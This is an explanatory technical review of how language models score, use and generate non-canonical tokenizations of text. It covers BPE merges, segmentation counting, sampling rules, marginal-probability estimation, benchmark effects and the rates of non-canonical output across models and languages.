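# How language models handle non-canonical tokenizations of familiar text

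## How one text can be split into tokens in many ways

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are characters, pieces of words or whole words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it, and always splits the same text the same way. For example, the tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens". But Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the vocabulary also contains "Tok", "en" and "s", which together spell the same word.

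Developers train models almost entirely on the split that the tokenizer produces for each text. How a model handles other splits of the same text therefore gives some evidence of what it has learned about words, beyond the tokens that usually represent them. Researchers have measured the probabilities that models assign to these alternative splits, used them as prompts, looked for them in generated text and traced them through the models' layers. Almost all of this work uses open models with up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger commercial models may behave differently.

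### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where a fixed list of whole words could never cover every name and compound. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo 2 among the models that use BPE.

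BPE learns its vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, and merges that pair into a new symbol. It then recounts the pairs and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. The merge list contains these merges in the order BPE learned them. Sennrich and colleagues did not count pairs across word boundaries, so none of their tokens spans two words. Many later tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters, which makes no difference for plain English letters.

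To encode a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges, always taking the one that stands highest in the list. Suppose the list has just five entries:

1. a + t
2. c + at
3. cat + s
4. c + a
5. t + s

The word "cats" starts as c, a, t, s. The first merge gives c, at, s, the second gives cat, s, and the third gives the single token "cats". The fourth and fifth merges do not apply here because the first merge has already joined the "a" to the "t". They would apply to words such as "car" and "its".

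The vocabulary now contains "ca", "ts", "at", "cat", "cats" and the four letters. These nine tokens can spell "cats" in seven ways, shown here with a slash for each cut: cats, cat/s, ca/ts, ca/t/s, c/at/s, c/a/ts and c/a/t/s. If every string of letters were a token, there would be eight ways, since each of the three gaps between letters could be cut or not. The missing one is c/ats, because no merge produces "ats".

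### Counting the segmentations

Counting from left to right is easier for anything longer than "cats". Let N(j) be the number of ways to split the first j letters into tokens, with N(0) = 1 for the empty string. Then N(j) is the sum, over every token that could end at letter j, of the number of ways to split the letters before that token.

- N(1) = 1, since only "c" spells the first letter.
- N(2) = 2. The last token is "a", with one way to spell the "c" before it, or "ca", with nothing before it.
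- N(3) = 4. The last token is "t" (two ways before it), "at" (one) or "cat" (one).
- N(4) = 7. The last token is "s" (four ways), "ts" (two) or "cats" (one).

This is dynamic programming: each count reuses the earlier ones, so the work grows slowly even when the answer is enormous. The total grows exponentially with the number of words, because the counts for separate words multiply. Ten words with seven segmentations each can be split in 7^10 ways, more than 282 million. Even if each word had only two segmentations, every further word would double the total. Geh and colleagues count 52 tokenizations of "Tokens" under the Llama 2 vocabulary. Six letters alone would allow at most 32, so the count presumably includes the space symbol that this tokenizer puts in front of a word. The one-paragraph abstract of their paper has more than 10^267 tokenizations.

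Nobody can list that many sequences, but a lattice can store them all compactly. It has a point before the first letter of the text, one between each pair of neighbouring letters, and one after the last. An arrow runs from one point to a later one wherever the letters between them form a token. For "cats" this takes five points and nine arrows, and each route from the first point to the last is one of the seven segmentations. Because tokens have a maximum length, the number of arrows grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of routes can grow exponentially. Geh and colleagues call their version a multi-valued decision diagram, and Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, build a similar lattice out of finite-state machines. A tree with a separate branch for every segmentation would need up to 2^(n−1) branches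 for n characters, according to *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is manageable for one token but not for a paragraph.

A lattice also makes it possible to draw a segmentation at random, with every segmentation equally likely, if each arrow is weighted by the number of routes that continue from its far end. In "cats", three routes continue after "c", two after "ca", and one each after "cat" and "cats", so the first token should be "c" with probability 3/7, "ca" with 2/7, and "cat" or "cats" with 1/7 each. After "c", the next token is "a" with probability 2/3 or "at" with 1/3. The segmentation c/at/s therefore has probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, the same as every other segmentation. If all four first tokens were equally likely, the unsplit word would have probability 1/4 instead.

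### Canonical and non-canonical tokenizations

The canonical tokenization of a text is the token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. A non-canonical tokenization is any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells exactly the same text. Vieira and colleagues give a round-trip test, in which a sequence is canonical if decoding it to text and tokenizing that text returns the same tokens. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the sequence t/he fails this test because it decodes to "the", which the tokenizer encodes as one token.

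The canonical sequence is not always the shortest. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Thinging" as three tokens, T/hing/ing, although Th/inging would need only two, because BPE applies merges in a fixed order and does not search for the longest match.

Re-tokenizing changes how a text is split into tokens but leaves the text itself exactly the same. Adding spaces ("c a t s") or misspelling a word ("catz") changes the text. Added spaces may also change the tokens for another reason, since many vocabularies attach a space to the word that follows it. The example vocabulary in the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, has separate entries for "bee" with and without a space in front. In one test, *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the correctly spelled "farmer", split into single characters, with the typo "farme" in its canonical tokens.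 Because re-tokenizing alters no letters, a change in spelling cannot be the reason a model does worse afterwards.

### How studies choose a segmentation

Because a text can be split in so many ways, every experiment needs a rule for choosing a tokenization. These rules differ enough that "random tokenization" may be a much more severe change in one paper than in another.

Zheng and colleagues sample uniformly from the tokenizations that are finer than the canonical one. They take each canonical token separately and either split it into smaller vocabulary tokens or leave it whole, weighting the choices as in the "cats" example so that every outcome is equally likely. This keeps all the canonical cuts, so no new token can cross one.

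Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, use a decision diagram to sample uniformly from all valid token sequences for a text. The sampled tokens can cross canonical token boundaries. Geh and colleagues give an example from the tokenizer of Google's Gemma, which encodes "tongueless" (with a space in front) as tong/uel/ess, although tongue/less is also valid. Splitting the canonical tokens further could never produce tongue/less, because the token "tongue" crosses the canonical boundary after "tong".

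*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) introduced a training method that predates both rules. BPE-dropout follows the usual encoding procedure, but at every step it discards each available merge with probability p, then applies the highest-ranking merge that remains, stopping when none does. With p = 0 the result is the canonical tokenization, and with p = 1 it is single characters. At values in between, tokens can cross canonical boundaries, because a lower-ranked merge may take letters that a discarded merge would have used.

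BPE-dropout's samples are far from uniform. Cognetta and colleagues ran it on the word "tokenization" with a dropout probability p of 0.1 and got the canonical split, to/ken/ization, 97.77% of the time. One reason is that a merge discarded at one step may be available again at the next. Zheng and colleagues vary p from 0.1 to 0.9 to get coarser or finer segmentations.

Character-level tokenization is deterministic because every character becomes its own token. English letters and punctuation can't be split further, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a byte-based tokenizer could in principle split it.

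The string "ats" is a small case in which the rules come apart. Under the toy merge list its canonical tokenization is at/s, and the vocabulary allows two others, a/ts and a/t/s. These are the probabilities that each rule gives to the three:

| Rule | at/s (canonical) | a/ts | a/t/s | Can cross canonical boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over finer splits | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | No |
| Uniform over all sequences | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes |
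| BPE-dropout, p = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Character-level | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

Steger and colleagues examine another rule, StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token and replaces it with two smaller ones. Because it only divides tokens, it can't produce one that spans a boundary between canonical tokens, and it also misses some splits within them. For example, it can't split "revolution" into re/vol/ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because the first split would have to produce one of them.

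Researchers compare segmentations from different rules by their length ratio, the number of tokens in a tokenization divided by the number in the canonical one. Character-level "cats" has a length ratio of 4, and a/t/s has a ratio of 1.5. Ratios below 1 occur, as with Th/inging, but Ghosh and Jyothi note that such cases are few. Uniform sampling tends to give high ratios because there are more ways to cut a word into several pieces than into one or two. The seven segmentations of "cats", for example, average about 2.6 tokens. BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 lengthens text much less, making sentences about 1.25 times as long in the translation data of Provilkov and colleagues.

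### What the model receives

A language model receives text only as a list of numerical token IDs. Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer looks up each ID in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector for each position, an arrangement that course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) depict as a stream. The value of this vector after a given layer is called the hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible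 next token.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so when a word is split into several pieces, attention is needed to combine them. Earlier pieces cannot draw on later ones, so only hidden states from the last piece onwards can contain information from the whole word.

Language models are usually trained in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Further training on conversations, with requests and replies in separate turns, makes it an instruction-tuned model.

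Tokenization does not obviously prepare a model for a familiar word that has been split differently. GPT-2 represents "the" as the single ID 1169, but t/he becomes 83 and 258, and th/e becomes 400 and 68. These IDs don't show that the three versions contain the same letters. Vieira and colleagues stress that a deterministic tokenizer will never put a non-canonical sequence into the training data, however large the corpus. Such sequences do occasionally appear in practice because a few developers vary the segmentation on purpose. According to Zheng and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek randomly split some punctuation tokens while training its V3 model.

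Instruction-tuned models cope rather well with non-canonical tokenizations in English, although it was natural to expect them to fail. The pieces "t" and "he" are at least common in other words, but some pieces are not. Sennrich and colleagues found that every "safeguar" in their training text had merged into "safeguard". A model trained on that text and then given safeguar/d would have to rely on an embedding for "safeguar" that it had never used as input.

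## The probability models assign to alternative segmentations

A language model can score any sequence of tokens, including sequences that its tokenizer would never produce. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these values for the tokens that actually occur. For three tokens, with the bar meaning "given", the formula is:

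P(t1, t2, t3) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × P(t3 | t1, t2)

A language model computes the probability of a token sequence with the chain rule, multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. None of these factors can be zero, because the softmax function turns the model's raw scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each token's score and dividing by the sum of these powers over the vocabulary. A power of e is positive however low the score, so every token sequence has a probability above zero, as Vieira and colleagues point out. Training on canonical text can make the segmentation t/he very unlikely but not impossible.

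### The marginal probability

Researchers usually treat the probability of the canonical sequence as the probability of the text. But a model can also produce the same text through other tokenizations, so the text's exact probability, called the marginal probability, is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations.

The string "ats" has three segmentations under the toy vocabulary: at/s, a/ts and a/t/s. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.02 to "at" as the first token and 0.005 to "a". After "at", it assigns 0.1 to "s". After "a", it assigns 0.001 to "ts" and 0.002 to "t". After a/t, it assigns 0.1 to "s".

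| Segmentation | Calculation | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| at/s (canonical) | 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.002 | 99.70% |
| a/ts | 0.005 × 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.25% |
| a/t/s | 0.005 × 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.05% |

The marginal probability is 0.002006, only slightly higher than the probability of the canonical sequence alone. The shares in the last column are more useful for comparing segmentations because they do not depend on how likely the text is.

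The case for using the marginal goes back to Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*. They argued that a score based on one tokenization depends on the quality of the tokenizer as well as the model, and that the tokenizer may split unfamiliar text badly. They trained English and German models on news and sampled 128 tokenizations of each test document. They used a unigram tokenizer, which assigns its own probability to each way of splitting a text. On English test news, summing over tokenizations lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, only from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which differed from the training data, the improvement reached 1.9%.

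Cao and Rimell also noticed that a word was much harder for the model to predict on its second appearance in a document if it was split into different tokens than on its first. Language models are normally good at repeating words they have just read, but in these models that ability depended at least partly on the exact tokens.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

The lattice makes it easy to count segmentations, because the number of ways to finish a text from a given point is the same whichever route led there. The probabilities of what follows may differ between routes, however, because a model's prediction depends on all the earlier tokens. There would still be an efficient way to calculate them if each token depended only on the one before it.

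Geh and colleagues proved that, for language models in general, deciding whether any tokenization of a text has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They also proved that computing the marginal is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any NP problem.

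Both proofs start from 3-SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause offers up to three alternatives, as in the two-clause formula "(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z)". The proof turns this formula into the string "abcabcabcdd" and uses a vocabulary of five tokens: a, bc, ab, c and d.

Each "abc" stands for one variable, and the vocabulary allows only two ways to split it: a/bc means the variable is true, and ab/c means it is false. The string has eight tokenizations, one for each assignment of x, y and z. Each "d" stands for a clause. Geh and colleagues define a model that gives a "d" probability 0.9 if the earlier splits make its clause true, and 0.025 otherwise. The splits are all equally likely. A tokenization that satisfies both clauses therefore gets a factor of 0.9 × 0.9 =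 0.81 from the two final tokens, while any other gets at most 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.0225. Finding out whether any tokenization's factor exceeds a threshold between these values is the same as finding out whether the formula has a solution. Trying every tokenization is easy with three variables but infeasible with several hundred.

For the marginal, the proof changes the probabilities so that each satisfying tokenization contributes nearly the same amount and all the others combined contribute almost nothing. Dividing the marginal by that amount and rounding gives the number of solutions.

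These are worst-case results about a model designed for the purpose. They assume that language models can represent any next-token probabilities, and they do not show that every real text is difficult. A computer can score all 52 tokenizations of "Tokens", for example, but for anything much longer, researchers have to search with a time limit or estimate from samples.

### Searching for a likelier segmentation

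Geh and colleagues looked for the most likely tokenization with a branch-and-bound search:

1. Score the canonical sequence and keep its probability as the value to beat.
2. Build other sequences from left to right, adding only tokens that fit the text.
3. Drop a partial sequence once its probability falls below the value to beat. Every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so no continuation can catch up.
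4. When a complete sequence beats the current value, keep that sequence and its probability instead.

In the "ats" example, the search keeps a partial sequence only if its probability is above 0.002. It keeps "a", which has a probability of 0.005. Adding "ts" lowers the probability to 0.000005, and adding "t" lowers it to 0.00001, so the search drops both sequences. It rejects "a" + "t" before scoring the final "s".

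They ran the search on a sentence about tokenization, adding a few words at a time, with a limit of one hour. The models were Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (2 billion) and Mamba (130 million). Unlike the other two, which are transformers, Mamba uses a running summary of the text instead of attention. The search returned the canonical sequence every time. But its running time grew exponentially with the length of the text, so for the longer versions this means only that it found nothing better within the hour.

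Llama 2 assigns almost all of the probability of "Tokens" to the canonical tokenization, Tok/ens, and the other 51 tokenizations share the rest. Vieira and colleagues show the same pattern for "Hello, world", where the canonical tokenization is the most probable of hundreds.

For some words, a non-canonical segmentation has a larger share than the canonical one. Gemma gives tong/uel/ess, the canonical segmentation of "tongueless", a share of 0.474 and tongue/less 0.518, leaving less than 0.01 for all others. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical Hyp/nop/atu/rist has a share of 0.0004, while Hyp/no/patu/rist has 0.9948.

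Gemma must have learned its preference for tongue/less from other text, presumably from words in which "less" follows a noun as a separate token. But meaningful word parts can't fully explain which splits are preferred, since the preferred split of "Hypnopaturist" breaks up "hypno".

### Estimating the marginal from samples

Geh and colleagues estimate the marginal with importance sampling, which draws only tokenizations of the text in question and then corrects the estimate for this restriction. A simpler method would be to let the model write freely and count how often it produces the text, but it would almost never produce a given text of any significant length.

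At each step, the sampler removes every token that does not match the next letters of the text. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one and draws a token from them. At the end of the text, it divides the model's original probability for the sequence by the probability of drawing that sequence. The estimate is the average of these quotients over many samples.

For "ats", only "at" and "a" can come first, and their probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005 are rescaled to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they sum to 1. After "at", the only possible next token is "s", so the sampler produces at/s with probability 0.8, and the quotient is 0.002 / 0.8 = 0.0025. It produces a/ts with probability 0.2 × 1/3, giving a quotient of 0.000075, and a/t/s with probability 0.2 × 2/3, giving 0.0000075. Weighted by the sampler's probabilities, the quotients average exactly 0.002006.

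In this example, one sample in five begins with "a", although the two segmentations that begin this way have only 0.3% of the probability. The sampler checks whether a token fits the text, but not how low a probability the model will assign to the tokens that must follow. A small number of samples can therefore give a poor estimate.

On strings short enough to compute the true marginal probability, the estimates approached it as the number of samples grew, but the canonical probability alone was just as close to it. On longer strings from a question-answering benchmark, the estimate was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. The estimates that differed widely from the canonical probability came from sets of samples that did not include the canonical sequence.

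*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best figures on how common words like "tongueless" are. Geh and colleagues built on its method. Its sampler goes through the text roughly word by word, scores up to 128 tokenizations of each word and draws one. In Wikipedia articles scored by GPT-2, the canonical split had a share above 0.999 for 90% of the words, including fairly long ones such as "amphibians" and "superficially". Its share was below one half for only 0.7% of the words, such as "temnospondyls", "brevirostrine" and "semiaquatic".

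Chirkova and colleagues also measured the effect on passages of 800 tokens, using GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Using the marginal probability instead of the canonical one usually improved bits per character by less than 0.5%. The gain was larger for Twitter posts (1.6% with GPT-2), transcribed speeches (2.0% with GPT-2) and Basque (1.3% with BLOOM). For French, the gain was only 0.1%.

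These percentages are easy to misread because they compare logarithms. On Wikipedia, GPT-2's gain was 0.005 bits per character, or 5 bits over 1,000 characters. At that length, the marginal probability would typically be 2^5 = 32 times the canonical probability, and the canonical sequence would have only about 3% of the total. For French, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.7. Even if the canonical split is much more probable for nearly every word, a long passage has many places where a rare word could be split differently. This fits the observation that models produce fully canonical texts less often as length increases.

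It may also explain a disagreement in the literature. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) notes that Chirkova and colleagues found the probability of non-canonical sequences negligible, while later papers concluded the opposite. This probability is negligible per character and for most single words, but may not be for a page.

Measurements on newer models are less direct. The same paper tested OLMo 2, an open model family from 2024, by blocking every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. This improved the score by less than 0.03%, and by slightly less in the 7-billion-parameter version than in the 1-billion one. Vieira and colleagues did the same to Llama 3.1 8B and found an improvement of about 1% on Wikipedia text, but none to the first decimal place on newspaper text. These tests follow the canonical sequence and look only one token ahead, so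 they underestimate the total non-canonical probability. For example, they miss tongue/less because "tongue" is a canonical way to begin a word, and the sequence only becomes non-canonical at "less", which the tests never reach.

Importance sampling can underestimate the total probability of a string's tokenizations. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, tested it on versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3, estimating the total probability of all tokenizations except the canonical one. For comparison, they listed every tokenization that splits one canonical token in two, added other short tokenizations at random until they had 1,000, and summed the probabilities. Because no sequence appears twice, the sum can't exceed the true value. Yet importance sampling, also with 1,000 samples, gave a lower estimate than this sum in 52% to 83% of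 cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Its average over infinitely many runs would be correct, but a typical run misses some of the sequences that matter and draws others repeatedly. The finding that estimated marginals barely exceed the canonical probability therefore deserves some caution for longer strings.

Pohl and colleagues also observed that much of the non-canonical probability belongs to sequences that are almost canonical, such as those with one token split in two. Very long segmentations, such as those into single characters, are far more numerous but contribute little.

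### Using the remainder to answer questions

The small probability that models assign to non-canonical tokenizations could still contain useful information. Geh and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, where the usual method picks the answer whose canonical tokens are most probable given the question. They kept the question canonical and included other tokenizations of the answers.

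They did this in two ways. One replaces the canonical probability with an estimate of the marginal from a limited number of samples. The other, a mixture, scores the answers separately by their canonical and non-canonical probabilities, rescales each set of scores to add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the two sets.

The rescaling can change which answer wins. Suppose answers A and B have canonical probabilities of 10 and 12, in some tiny unit, and non-canonical probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 in the same unit. Adding each answer's two probabilities leaves B ahead. After rescaling, B leads by 55% to 45% on the canonical side, but A leads by 75% to 25% on the non-canonical side. With equal weights, A wins by 60% to 40%.

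The benchmarks were HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene), SocialIQA (everyday social situations) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), with 1,000 test questions from each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of samples and the weight on the canonical tokenization in brackets. Both values were chosen on separate held-out questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Canonical only | Estimated marginal (samples) | Mixture (canonical weight) |
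|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | HellaSwag | 59.6 | 60.4 (41) | 59.7 (0.34) |
| Llama 2 7B | SocialIQA | 44.1 | 45.4 (238) | 44.8 (0.32) |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenBookQA | 30.8 | 33.1 (7) | 34.0 (0.02) |
| Gemma 2B | HellaSwag | 54.7 | 55.8 (256) | 55.8 (0.64) |
| Gemma 2B | SocialIQA | 48.7 | 48.9 (140) | 48.8 (0.48) |
| Gemma 2B | OpenBookQA | 30.2 | 31.0 (163) | 30.6 (0.58) |
| Mamba 130M | HellaSwag | 32.4 | 31.6 (256) | 31.6 (0.52) |
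| Mamba 130M | SocialIQA | 39.1 | 40.9 (256) | 39.8 (0) |
| Mamba 130M | OpenBookQA | 16.6 | 22.3 (1) | 17.6 (0) |

Both methods beat the canonical score in eight of the nine cases. The exception is Mamba on HellaSwag, which lost 0.8 points either way.

The gains from the estimated marginal are odd because the true marginal is supposed to be almost the same as the canonical probability, so a perfect estimate should pick almost the same answers as the canonical probability does. However, the gains appear before the estimate has converged. With few samples, errors in the estimate can give non-canonical sequences far more influence than their probability warrants, and this sometimes helps.

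The largest gain in the table, Mamba's 5.7 points on OpenBookQA with one sample per answer, is also the least convincing. Guessing among OpenBookQA's four options would score 25%, well above Mamba's canonical score of 16.6%, so any method that makes the choice more random would move the score towards 25%. Mamba's gain on SocialIQA does not have this problem, because its canonical score there was already above the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

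Several of the other gains are too small to be strong evidence individually. If a new scoring method changes 5% of 1,000 answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points. Gemma's gains on SocialIQA, 0.1 and 0.2 points, are well within that. Eight of the nine comparisons show improvement, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if each were an independent coin toss, but they are not independent because the three models answered the same benchmarks.

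The sample count and the weight for the new methods were chosen on held-out questions, so the gains do not come from fitting the test set. But the canonical baseline had no such settings to tune. Adjusting the canonical scores in some other way, for example for answer length, might produce part of the same gain.

The mixture result for Llama 2 on OpenBookQA is harder to dismiss, because accuracy rose by 3.2 points with 98% of the weight on non-canonical sequences. Even if the gain is partly luck, ranking the answers by those sequences worked about as well as ranking them by the canonical ones, or better.

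Pohl and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication on newer models. They compared canonical scoring with non-canonical scoring alone on 250 questions each from OpenBookQA, MedMCQA (medical exams) and ARC (school science). Canonical scoring was more accurate in nearly every case. Gemma 3 27B scored 84.0% on OpenBookQA and 93.4% on ARC with canonical scoring, but 67.5% and 81.1% with the non-canonical sum described above. Both Llama 2 models did about 2 to 4 points better on MedMCQA without the canonical sequence, and Gemma 3 1B also did better without it on OpenBookQA with one of the two estimates. On 250 questions, differences of this size may well be noise. Pohl and colleagues did not test a mixture, so it remains unknown whether a small non-canonical weight would help a stronger model as it helped Llama 2.

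Gemma's accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the estimate. On the same OpenBookQA questions, the 27-billion-parameter model scored only 46.0% with importance sampling, more than 20 points below the other non-canonical score. The sampler itself can therefore cause low accuracy.

They also had Gemma 3 write four German and four Czech translations of each of 150 English sentences, then picked the most probable one in each language. The chosen translations were almost equally good whether they used canonical or non-canonical probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four candidates may have been about equally good and they didn't compare the results with a random pick.

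Gemma's 81.1% accuracy on ARC is still far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. This shows that a non-canonical sequence can be informative even when it is much less likely than the canonical tokenization of the same answer. The choice between answers depends only on how their non-canonical sequences compare with each other, and those of the wrong answers are usually even less likely. Many of the sequences differ from the canonical one by a single split, so the result does not show that Gemma can handle heavily fragmented text.

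## Alternative segmentations in text that models generate

Models also generate non-canonical token sequences. The text looks the same to readers however the model split it. To detect these sequences, researchers use the round-trip test, in which they decode the token IDs that the model sampled, encode the resulting text again and compare the two lists of IDs. The canonical rate is the share of generated sequences for which the two lists match.

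Some mismatches have causes other than segmentation. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, excluded replies that ended in the middle of a multi-byte character and replies that spelled out one of the tokenizer's special markers in ordinary tokens. Many commercial services return only the text and the number of tokens, so researchers can't run the round-trip test. They can still look for identical outputs with different token counts, but they will miss alternative segmentations that have the same number of tokens.

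### Why long outputs are less often canonical

When Geh and colleagues had models write without a prompt, the share of samples with canonical tokenizations fell as the samples grew longer. The large majority of the non-canonical samples were not English prose, and many were code or text in languages with characters outside the basic Latin alphabet.

This fall can occur even when the canonical sequence has nearly all the probability of most short strings. Suppose each new token has a 0.1% chance of making a sequence non-canonical. The chance that a sequence is still canonical after n tokens is then 0.999^n, which is about 90% for 100 tokens, 61% for 500 and 37% for 1,000.

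The calculation assumes that adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence cannot make it canonical. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proved this for BPE and two other common kinds of tokenizer. Some exceptions occur in practice because most tokenizers split the text into chunks before applying merges. For example, Vieira and colleagues note that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks at the end of a text as one token, but as two tokens if the word "I" follows. If a model writes the line breaks as two tokens, the sequence is non-canonical until the model adds "I".

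The calculation also assumes that non-canonical tokens occur independently, but they tend to cluster. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate longer Wikipedia texts into German and tracked words whose first appearance was non-canonical. When these words appeared again, the model always repeated the same non-canonical split in 88% of cases, always used the canonical split in 10%, and mixed the two in 2%. At the same average rate of non-canonical tokens, clustering leaves more sequences fully canonical. If non-canonical tokens came in groups of four, an average rate of 0.1% would mean one group per 4,000 tokens, and about 78% of 1,000-token sequences would be fully canonical.

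### The influence of the prompt

Text written in response to a prompt stays canonical for longer. In *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, the canonical rate of prompted text starts to fall at roughly 512 tokens. In the post's preliminary measurements, each non-canonical token raised the odds that the next word would be non-canonical by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2 on average. For OLMo 7B, the factor was 2.6 at a distance of one or two words and 1.35 at thirty to sixty. The authors caution that other random disturbances of the context might have a similar effect, since they also make the model less certain about what comes next.

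A commenter on the post found that spontaneous non-canonical output was uncommon, making up 0 to 5% of tokens depending on the context. Rates near 5% must come from unusual contexts, because at 5% fewer than one in a hundred 100-token texts would be entirely canonical.

The commenter also produced such output on purpose, by asking models to write "key" immediately followed by "board". Several models generated the two tokens key/board, although "keyboard" is a single token. Llama 3.2 1B did this in all eight outputs that contained the right word. It also wrote "lighthouse" as two tokens in all six outputs, but split "inside" in only one of three. These samples are small, and several other prompts the commenter tried did not work.

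### Other languages and the price of an answer

Chatzi and colleagues provide the most detailed figures for ordinary tasks. They asked models to translate short Wikipedia texts, correct typing errors or rephrase a passage, and ran each prompt 100 times. They also used MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems in several languages. In German, between 5% and 29% of the outputs were non-canonical:

| Task (German) | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
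|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6% | 18% |
| Correcting errors | 10% | 19% |
| Rephrasing | 6% | 5% |
| Word problems | 22% | 29% |

The rates may be highest for word problems because worked solutions tend to be longer than the other outputs.

Commercial providers usually charge by the token, so two customers can pay different prices for the same text. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B translated a sentence into German twice with identical wording. One version had 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model split "südöstlichen" ("south-eastern") and "Brasilien" differently. The 28-token version would cost 7.7% more. Where such differences occurred in German, they reached about 15%.

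The study included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the phenomenon is not limited to small open models. Google's Gemini was the only model that never produced the same German text with two different token counts, though a few of its outputs (under 1%) were non-canonical. In both Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of the prompts led GPT-5 mini to produce identical texts with different token counts. Each prompt had 100 chances to produce such a pair, so the share of affected answers could be much lower.

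### Forcing the output to be canonical

Vieira and colleagues propose two ways to stop a model from writing non-canonical sequences. The first, conditioning, leaves the model unchanged and restricts what it can produce. In the global version, one could generate complete texts and discard any that fail the round-trip test. This preserves the proportions between the canonical texts, but it is slow when the canonical rate is low. At a rate of 25%, it takes an average of four attempts per usable text.

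At each step, the local version blocks every token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With BPE this takes little computation, because each new token only has to be checked against the one before it. But blocking tokens distorts the relative probabilities of the canonical texts. Suppose a model starts with "key" or "mouse", each with probability 1/2. After "mouse" it always stops. After "key" it stops half the time and otherwise adds "board", which would make the non-canonical key/board. Throwing away the non-canonical texts leaves "key" with probability 1/3 and "mouse" with 2/3. Blocking "board" leaves both at 1/2, so "key" appears too often. Vieira and colleagues can correct for this by sampling many texts and weighting them appropriately.

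Their second method, canonicality by construction, builds the blocking into the model and then trains it further. This is meant to free the parameters that the model would otherwise use to learn which sequences are canonical.

They measured the effect on text that the models had not seen in training, using log-loss, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text (lower is better). Global conditioning divides the probability of every canonical sequence by the canonical rate, so it always lowers the loss by log2(1 / canonical rate). A reduction of one bit therefore means a canonical rate of 50%. The last column of this table shows the rates calculated with this formula from the Wikipedia results.

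| Model | Original loss (bits per text) | Local | Global | Implied canonical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 | 27% |
| GPT-2 medium | 334.1 | 333.2 | 332.2 | 27% |
| GPT-2 large | 320.8 | 319.1 | 319.6 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 286.7 | 284.4 | 285.2 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 264.6 | 262.0 | 263.7 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 | 38% |

Both versions improved every score by less than 1%. The implied canonical rates look low because they apply to whole texts generated without a prompt, up to 1,024 tokens long for GPT-2. The rates are estimates from 2,000 samples per model.

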